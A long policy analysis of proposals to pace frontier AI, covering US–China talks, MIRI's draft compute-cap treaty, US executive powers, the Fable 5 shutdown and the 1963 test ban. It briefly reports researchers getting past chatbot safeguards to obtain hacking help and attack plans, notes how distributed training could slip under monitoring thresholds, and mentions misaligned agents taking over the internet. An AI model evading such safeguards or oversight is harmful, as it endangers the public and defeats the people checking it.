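A pause would bind every frontier developer in both countries, and inspectors would have to be confident that nobody was training a better model anywhere. Amodei lists it last and calls it "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. In November he went further, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first, the benefits of AI are large, and he believes it can be built safely.

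Only the first of these depends on verification, so Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If he would, better inspection could change his mind. Otherwise, no inspection system will make him support a pause.

Lifland would reverse the order and have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. He and Amodei differ mainly over how much time safety work needs. Lifland thinks it will take many years, not one or two, to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence. No American lead is that long, so he considers an international agreement nearly necessary.

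### How China answered Amodei

The phrase "Cold War playbook" came from an editorial that the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, ran on 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’ tactic* (2026) clearly attributes it to the newspaper. Stan's headline, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), less precisely credits the idea to the Chinese government.

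Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's commerce ministry, which was defending Chinese companies against American accusations of distillation, said the United States was pursuing a monopoly of the AI industry.

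The measures Amodei proposed alongside a limit provoked these replies more than the idea of a limit did. He asked Washington to keep restricting sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. He reasons that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits later. That is in tension with his own warning that a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. He can reply that the narrow agreements don't have to wait for a wider lead, and that American companies could pace themselves in the meantime.

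*Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci's letter to The Straits Times, grants that the export controls may be sound but argues that calling China a "grave danger" makes talks harder to hold. Falcucci would rather start from what both countries stand to lose. The damage should not be exaggerated, however, since China agreed to the AI dialogue with the United States within two weeks of the editorial.

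### Who would gain from a limit?

The Global Times suspected a plan to hold China back, while Trump said on the same Monday that slowing down could let China overtake the United States. Some American strategists agree with him. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from AI's potential to amplify a state's power. An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, argues that China knows it is behind and would benefit if everyone else slowed while it tried to speed up. The analysis compares this to German conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control. It also argues that counting and capping AI like a class of weapons is a mistake, because AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on a country's whole industrial base.

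Even if the United States and China both complied with a limit on AI, its form would determine who gained. If both agreed to build nothing more capable than today's best American model, Chinese developers could continue until they matched it, which would take four to seven months at their recent pace, and the American lead would disappear. If both instead agreed to advance at half their present speed, Chinese developers would need eight to fourteen months to reach today's American level, and the Americans would still be ahead by then. Because a ceiling favours the country that is behind and a speed limit preserves the leader's advantage, Washington has reason to refuse the first and Beijing the second, particularly if export controls stay in place. A workable agreement might have to combine the two limits or compensate one side in another way.

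### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed set of terms so far comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods. Its researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. The paper contains draft treaty text that would postpone superintelligence until people can develop it safely, a delay of "potentially decades". The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join.

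The core of the draft is a set of thresholds for training compute:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to declare the run beforehand and let the coalition monitor it.
- Smaller runs would remain free.
- Nobody could add more than 10^23 operations of further training to an existing model. Without this rule, companies could simply keep improving the models they already have.

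The ceiling is one hundredth of the 10^26 run calculated earlier, and well below what developers have already used to train leading models. People could keep using existing AI, but companies could not train a larger successor.

The coalition would have to know where the chips are to enforce the thresholds. The draft would require owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, to keep them in declared, monitored facilities. States would consolidate scattered chips so that inspectors had fewer sites to watch, and the coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards.

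The figure of 16 makes sense given the thresholds. At 40% of their capacity, 16 H100s do about 6.4×10^15 operations a second, so they would take 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. Someone with 1,600 hidden chips could break the 10^24 ceiling in 18 days. The coalition could therefore tolerate missing a few small owners, but it would need to find every warehouse with that many chips.

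The draft would also bar scientists from working on more efficient ways to train advanced models, or on techniques that make the agreement harder to verify, because such advances would undermine these limits. For example, if 100 groups of 15 chips could train a model together efficiently over the internet, they would pass the ceiling in under three weeks, and no group would be large enough to need declaring.

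Inspectors would visit declared facilities and could demand access to any place they suspected (a "challenge inspection" in arms control). Under the draft, countries would also rely on their own intelligence and on whistleblowers, who would need legal protection. To enforce the research ban, inspectors would have to know what skilled people are working on, which they couldn't learn from satellites or chip registers. If a state inside or outside the coalition tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military force. Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could restrain rivals without any treaty.

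The researchers admit that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets and that the AI industry would lose money. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative could be human extinction. Someone who puts that risk at one in a thousand will weigh the drawbacks very differently, so much of the disagreement about the draft is about how likely disaster is.

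The research ban is harder to defend, even for people who share MIRI's fears. Governments keep some nuclear weapons research secret, but that work needs rare materials and mostly takes place in state laboratories. Thousands of people in universities and companies study AI training methods, often with little more than a computer. A ban could slow them and stop them from publishing, which may delay progress without stopping it.

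The draft is also a year old. Claude already leads part of Anthropic's model research, so the existing models that the draft would let people keep running could find the better methods it forbids. The coalition could lower its thresholds, but it would have to monitor how people use large models as well as how they train them.

The MIRI researchers acknowledge that nobody will adopt the agreement immediately, and present it as an end goal to be reached in stages. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, called a treaty a "non-starter" in Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to make a deal directly after an AI disaster with a real death toll, but warns that the technology to verify China's compliance does not exist yet. If he is right, a detailed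 draft still has some value, because leaders in a crisis would have little time to write one.

### An atomic energy agency for AI?

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. The proposed agency would inspect AI systems above some threshold of capability or compute, require audits and restrict deployment. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported the idea the following month. Such an agency would enforce limits, but governments would still have to decide what those limits were.

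The nuclear agency has an advantage that an AI agency would lack, because its inspectors measure a physical substance. They compare a state's accounts with the plutonium and uranium actually present, and they treat about 8 kilograms of missing plutonium as potentially enough for a bomb. An AI agency could count chips in a similar way, but the dangerous product is a file containing the model's weights. Someone could copy that file, and inspectors would find nothing missing.

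Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspection of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open. An AI agency that gave its most powerful members a similar exemption would miss almost every frontier developer, so it would have to start with the United States and China, the two countries best able to refuse.

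Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from the University of Pennsylvania, concludes that traditional arms control is poorly suited to advanced AI. It suggests alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. But while inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, they have no comparable way to tell a military model from a civilian one, since the same model can plan deliveries for a hospital or an army.

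Time is another obstacle. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the nuclear agency in December 1953, and it began work in 1957. The Korea Times' article suggests moving gradually from voluntary pledges between laboratories and independent evaluation to binding rules and finally an international enforcement body. The slowdown would come first, to allow time for building the checks. That order would require each side to trust the other for a year or two, and the lack of trust is the reason for wanting checks. As long as Trump opposes new global bodies, such an agency would more likely grow out of a small technical team serving the US–China dialogue than out of the United Nations.

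### What inspectors would have to know

| Proposal | What it limits | Whom it binds | What an inspector would have to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Named uses and behaviours | Every state that signs, and its companies | How armies and agencies use AI, and how models behave in tests |
| Ban on AI help with biological weapons | Assistance from models, and possibly unscreened DNA orders | AI developers and DNA suppliers in both countries | Whether models refuse, and whether every supplier screens |
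| Testing before release | Release of untested models | Frontier developers in both countries | Whether the tests were adequate, and whether the released model is the one tested |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | The rate at which AI improves AI | Frontier developers in both countries | When each model was finished, and what the company then used it for |
| Full pause | All training of more capable models | Frontier developers in both countries | That nobody is training such a model at any site, declared or hidden |
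| MIRI draft agreement | Training above 10^24 operations, large undeclared groups of chips, and some research | Coalition members, with pressure on everyone else | Where nearly all AI chips are, what they are calculating, and what researchers are working on |
| International AI agency | Whatever its members agree | Its members, which would have to include the United States and China | The same facts as for the limit it enforces, with access that both powers accept |

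## What limits can a leader impose at home?

An American president can force a company to withdraw a frontier model within hours, as the Trump administration did in June 2026. Stopping a company from training one is much harder, because no statute clearly gives the president that power. A ceiling on training compute, a compulsory licence or a speed limit backed by fines would need an act of Congress. Leaders elsewhere have different powers, but most of their controls also apply to releasing models rather than developing them.

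### What a president can do alone

A president can use an executive order to tell federal agencies what to test, buy or investigate, but the order binds a private company only where a statute already gives the president that authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that courts would likewise block an AI permit system that had no statute behind it. The next president can also undo an order. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 made developers test their models and report to the government, and Trump revoked it in January 2025, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* recounts.

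Biden had based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Under this law, a president can direct scarce materials, collect information about an industry, and make companies put government orders first. The law could probably support a new duty to report large training runs, but it would be a strange basis for forbidding them, because Congress wrote it to support production.

A US president's emergency powers mostly cover foreign dealings. Once the president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets him block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. He could use it to stop a Chinese company from renting American compute, but it would give him little power over an American company training a model on its own chips.

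Export controls give the US government more power at home than their name suggests. The Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone shares software or technical information with a foreigner, even one who works in California. It can impose this requirement by letter to a single company, and Congress has exempted its decisions from most ordinary court review. However, export controls cannot recall a model whose weights are already public (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

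The government is also a large customer, so it can set conditions on what it buys. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy and ideological neutrality first, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan And Accompanying Executive Orders*. A company can avoid such conditions by not selling to the government, but officials can go further. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. The dispute is still in court, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

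### The June order

Trump began his second term by telling officials to end Biden's measures on advanced AI. His approach changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had a breakthrough ability to find and exploit software flaws. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which still opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation".

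According to Just Security, the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, reviews a model by testing its hacking ability with a classified method, then decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer gives the government access for 30 days, down from the 90 that officials first planned. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" who receive the model before anyone else. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or specify when the public may have the model. Because the review covers only hacking, a model that was dangerous mainly for its knowledge of biology might not qualify.

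All of this is formally voluntary. The order says nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials finished the detailed framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still withheld key documents after the agreement.

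De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may reasonably review such models before release, but objects to the secrecy. She points out that officials have long published how strong encryption must be before export rules apply, while keeping their testing methods classified, and that they could do the same for AI.

### Nineteen days without Fable

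On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls, which the order had not mentioned. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use its new model, Fable 5, or the model's restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had reportedly got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it do hacking work that they were meant to block. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* says the letter reportedly relied on the Export Control Reform Act and on rules about military and intelligence uses.

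The Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply, and that the ban covered its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, although the order legally applied only to foreigners.

Anthropic said that other models on the market could do the same things and that defenders routinely did such work. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. A White House official told Politico anonymously that the controls were a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us". The government never publicly identified a specific threat, so it is hard to say who was right.

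A second letter on 26 June restored access for certain trusted partners, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos remained available only to approved American organisations. At the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it released the model widely only after officials approved it in July.

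### Does this amount to licensing?

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. He makes the argument at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress. He writes that no single step creates a licence, but that together the steps let the president decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. A company that has watched the government switch off a competitor's best product will not treat the next request as optional. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with very different politics, had reached nearly the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

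This is a persuasive description of what happened that month, when two leading developers waited for official permission to sell their models. It is less clear whether a stable system exists, since it rests on one order and one request. Businesses can read the rules for a normal licence and appeal a refusal, but here the Commerce Department published nothing, so the next company cannot know what would trigger a ban. Conner worries more about favouritism. A president could give early access to his own party or hold back a competitor of a company his family had invested in. Conner would still let presidents temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote in Congress to overrule them.

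Other critics object to the restrictions themselves. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, told Trump in June that both customers and American AI companies would suffer if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight. Two weeks after Fable returned, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights, which would let users download copies that Washington could not switch off.

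### The White House Accord

The administration then turned to persuasion. On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and use, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor to check again, and reports the results to an independent committee of its board.

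The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord names no government auditor or common testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests.

The accord does now have deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet. Outsiders will soon be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor, but they will learn less about whether the auditor found anything.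 A company could also meet every deadline while developing more capable models as fast as it liked.

### What needs Congress

Only Congress can create a compulsory licence, set fines for breaking it and pay for the staff to run it. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent director, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. An office of that size could not supervise training at every frontier company.

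Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* explained before the election that any AI bill therefore needs support from both parties. Democrats would now need four Republican senators to pass one. To override a Trump veto, they would need eleven, along with about thirty Republicans in the House.

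Even a bill with those votes could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether model weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licence either way. Published research clearly counts as speech, so the ban on certain AI research in MIRI's draft treaty would be harder to defend in American courts than the treaty's cap on compute.

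State laws further complicate what limits a US president can impose. California and New York already require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and descriptions of their models' risks. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told agencies to look for ways to withhold grants from states that passed them, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"*. An executive order can't override those laws outright, but Congress could.

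### Would Congress act?

Voters have given politicians a reason to limit AI at home. In an NBC exit poll, more than half said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. By CNBC's count, voters also sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. These results are weaker evidence of support for an international limit than they appear. People who object to a data centre often object to its noise, water use or effect on their electricity bill, and moving it to another county would satisfy them.

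Several Democrats have specific plans. Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, has promised an early hearing on AI. In a government audit she had requested, investigators got past the safeguards of four popular chatbots in less than 12 hours each and put together largely viable attack plans, as MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to make companies disclose and audit their work on recursive self-improvement. Her version could plausibly attract a few Republicans, but the government would only learn how fast self-improvement was going. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw superintelligence permanently.

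Companies are spending money on both sides. Leading the Future, a campaign group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives, opposes strict state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group in February 2026, and in June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's own legislative proposals. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have backed Amodei's call for pacing, but neither endorsed a full plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also publicly supported the employees' letter that asked Washington to prepare for pacing.

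### Amodei's five principles

Amodei has gone further than his competitors in saying what a law should contain. His essay of 30 November sets out five principles, which Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarise:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of a powerful model before training or deploying it.
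- Models would have to pass government-approved tests and outside audits, and a failure could block deployment.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company, with access like an employee's.
- A new frontier model would have to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before helping to build its successor.
- Companies could not train or deploy more capable models until they met matching safety standards.

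The first three would require companies to do things they already do voluntarily. The last would be new and by far the strongest, because a company that kept failing the standard would have to stop. It is also the least defined. Amodei would let someone set the standards, and whoever set them would control the pace of the whole industry.

He also wants the federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every rule. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to show that he is serious, and will wait longer if its security isn't good enough by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

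Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Casar said that slowing down was not enough. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Republicans have mostly followed Trump in resisting new rules, and that the White House may resist any Democratic bill too.

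### Who would watch the companies?

The embedded evaluators matter most for an international agreement because they could observe things that can't be learned from satellite images or chip counts. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside large banks. The evaluators would examine training methods as well as finished models, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access in October. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

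In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) rejects the comparison with banks for much the same reason as Sinha. He also argues that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's engineers and do similar work for a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If Anthropic's backers pay them properly, their independence suffers in another way. This reminds him of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

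Karpf also says every part of the September plan would serve the interests of Anthropic, the company then leading the race, though he believes Amodei is sincere. He argues that rivals would have to adopt tests Anthropic already ran, and that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone selling shares. The shares went on sale in November and rose more than 8% on the day Amodei published his five principles.

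Amodei in effect agrees about self-regulation. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that nobody should trust it as a complete solution, and the November essay proposes making evaluators a legal requirement. His position on state laws has also become less convenient for Anthropic. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that a federal law should override state rules on the safety functions it covered, but by November he wanted states to be free to go further in most areas. The waiting period might hurt Anthropic more than other companies if it really relies on its own models for a large share of its research. However, large companies can bear fixed compliance costs more easily than small ones.

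A narrower version of Karpf's practical objection still holds, which is that someone other than the company should choose and pay the evaluators. Mowshowitz, who likes the idea, says that companies are already giving evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

An agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to delay their next models by three months might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a court could treat the delay like a deal between oil companies to pump less. Customers could sue for three times their losses. Safety is a weak defence, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings.

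Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support", The Indian Express reported. Without that support, a company can still delay its own model, as Anthropic has done, and competitors can lobby together for a law that slows all of them. Competitors can also write common safety standards, as the signatories of the Accord have agreed to do, with less legal risk than if they agreed on timing or quantity.

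The Justice Department could state in writing that it would not sue over such an agreement, but private plaintiffs and state governments still could. The Defense Production Act offers more protection. It lets the government approve a voluntary agreement between companies for the sake of national defence, and companies that follow the agreement gain a legal defence against competition suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision for medical supplies in 2020. Nobody has tried it for a slowdown, and it would not protect the companies from European competition law. Still, if the companies were willing, it may be the closest a president could come to limiting the pace of AI development without Congress.

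### Britain, China and the European Union

A British prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass a law within months, so Burnham would find it easier than Trump to legislate. His problem is the limited reach of the government's powers over AI companies. Ministers can already block takeovers of these companies on national security grounds, but the AI Security Institute has relied on developers' consent to test their models.

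China's government tightly controls which AI products the public can use. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register chatbots and similar services with the internet regulator before offering them to the public. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, describes this as a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may say, and warns that American pre-release checks could turn into the same thing. But the Chinese rules were written mainly to control content, and they exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public. Xi could probably stop a training run with a phone call, but a foreign government would have trouble finding out whether he had done so.

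The European Union has the most developed law and few frontier companies. Its AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. These duties also apply to American companies that sell in Europe. But companies may still train models above the threshold, and a company could avoid the duties by keeping its best model out of the European market.

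### What domestic limits do for talks abroad

Chinese officials would judge an American promise by the law behind it. If Trump offered Xi a limit that rested on an executive order, they would remember how quickly Trump cancelled Biden's. A statute would be harder to reverse, and its penalties would give companies a reason to obey. The June shutdown showed that Washington can cut off a model quickly, but not that it can stop training, which Anthropic could have continued with its American staff while the public had no access.

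Domestic rules would also help foreign inspectors. If every developer had to register its large training runs and keep records for outside evaluators, the inspectors could check those records against the developer's chips and electricity use. The June order provides one useful part of such a system. According to an analysis in Just Security, the NSA's benchmark could become part of a workable compulsory system because it measures when a model's hacking skills cross a dangerous threshold. But the benchmark is secret, so the two countries would need a version they could both see before China could check compliance with it.

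The main objection is that a country that has slowed down has less to offer in negotiations. If Congress imposed the 60-to-90-day wait on American developers now, China would benefit without conceding anything. Amodei's answer is to tighten the chip controls on China at the same time.

Congress could also make the limit conditional, so that it lapsed on a fixed date unless China had adopted an equivalent. President John F. Kennedy set a similar condition in 1963, when he said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. A conditional limit would force American developers to plan for two sets of rules, and Beijing could gain several months by delaying its reply.

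## How did Kennedy and Khrushchev reach the 1963 nuclear test ban?

When Kennedy promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere unless other countries did, the United States had been negotiating a test ban with Britain and the Soviet Union for almost five years. The three governments had argued about inspection for most of that time, but they agreed within ten days once they left out underground tests. In August 1963 they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty (also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty), which forbids nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water.

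### Fallout and pressure to stop

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American records. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb was almost twice as powerful as its designers expected. Its radioactive fallout made about 5,000 square miles hazardous to human life and sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. Protests against testing spread around the world.

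President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to stop nuclear testing, partly because of how his country looked abroad. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his advisers that May. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union.

The Soviet government argued that a ban would need no inspectors. The official history in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* quotes a 1956 letter in which Premier Nikolai Bulganin told Eisenhower that other countries would record any nuclear explosion. Eisenhower replied publicly that the Soviet Union was big enough to hide all but the largest tests. Whether tests could be hidden was partly a question of fact, so in 1958 the two sides asked scientists to study it.

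### The 1958 Conference of Experts

Scientists from eight countries, four from each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva in July and August 1958. They examined four ways of detecting a test from a distance. Aircraft can collect radioactive debris, and instruments on the ground can pick up the blast's pressure wave, its electromagnetic pulse or the shaking of the earth.

The experts concluded that a network of about 170 control posts, supported by ships and aircraft, could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT). It could also identify 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They agreed that inspectors would sometimes have to visit a site to find out whether an earthquake or a bomb had shaken it. But they did not settle who would staff the posts or decide when a visit was necessary.

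The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did too. All three powers hurried through a last round of tests that autumn, then observed a moratorium from early November 1958 while their diplomats negotiated in Geneva.

### Why underground tests were the sticking point

If a nuclear bomb explodes deep enough underground, little or no debris escapes, and distant observers can detect the explosion only from the shaking of the ground. Small earthquakes also shake the ground, and seismologists in the 1950s often could not tell the two apart.

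In late 1958 the US Air Force unit that monitored foreign tests analysed recordings from new American underground explosions. It reported that small explosions were harder to identify, and small earthquakes more common, than the Geneva experts had thought. White House scientists announced these findings in January 1959, and Soviet delegates dismissed them as a diversion.

They had reason to be suspicious. Burr and Montford report that the Air Force's estimate of the number of small Soviet earthquakes was "too high by a significant factor". The work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. The State Department's history repeats the original finding without mentioning the correction.

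Critics of a ban also pointed out that a country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a huge underground cavity. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that a 100-kiloton explosion might then look like one of half a kiloton. To rule out every Soviet tremor of that size, inspectors would have to visit about 1,715 sites a year, though this figure relied on the mistaken earthquake data. The cavity would be hard to dig. Even for a 10-kiloton bomb, it would need a volume of about a million cubic metres, equal to a cube 100 metres on each side. Still, Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

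In early 1960 the United States proposed getting round the problem by banning all tests except underground ones below about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted on condition that the powers also suspended these smaller tests while their scientists improved detection. Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, were to settle the remaining details at a summit in Paris that May. But on 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed.

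### The moratorium breaks down

The moratorium rested on public statements, with no treaty or inspections. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer felt bound by it, though it would give notice before testing. France, which had never joined, tested four bombs between February 1960 and April 1961. When Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised the possibility in 1961 that the Soviet Union was cheating, the head of the CIA said that detecting a small test would be a "matter of luck".

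At the end of August 1961, during a confrontation over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing. It exploded a bomb on 1 September, so it must have been preparing while its diplomats were negotiating. The United States took two weeks to respond with a small underground test and almost eight months to begin a series in the atmosphere, although Kennedy had political as well as practical reasons for the delay. This was a breakout, as the term is used for AI limits, and American officials learned from it the value of being ready to resume testing.

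In October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever tested. Together, the United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

### Twenty inspections or three?

An annual quota of inspections was meant to settle a dispute over the Soviet Union's demand for a veto on each visit. In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested that a fixed number would make voting unnecessary. The two sides took more than a year to name their numbers, and they never agreed on one.

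| When | American and British position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1960 | 20 a year | 3 a year |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20, depending on the number of suspicious events | 3 |
| November 1961 | Inspections still required | None |
| Winter 1962–63 | 8 to 10, later 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Some inspections, if the ban covered underground tests | None |

The Americans arrived at 20 inspections a year by asking to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors above a certain size, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. If inspectors chose among these at random and always recognised a test site, 20 visits would give them a 20% chance of catching a single secret test and a 67% chance of catching at least one of five. With three visits, the chances would fall to 3% and 14%.

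Intelligence reports could have pointed inspectors to the most likely sites. But Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, wrote in 1959 that an inspection had only a "very small" chance of success. Secretary of State Christian Herter said Eisenhower wanted only a "reasonable level of deterrence", enough to make a government hesitate to cheat, but conservative senators wanted much greater certainty.

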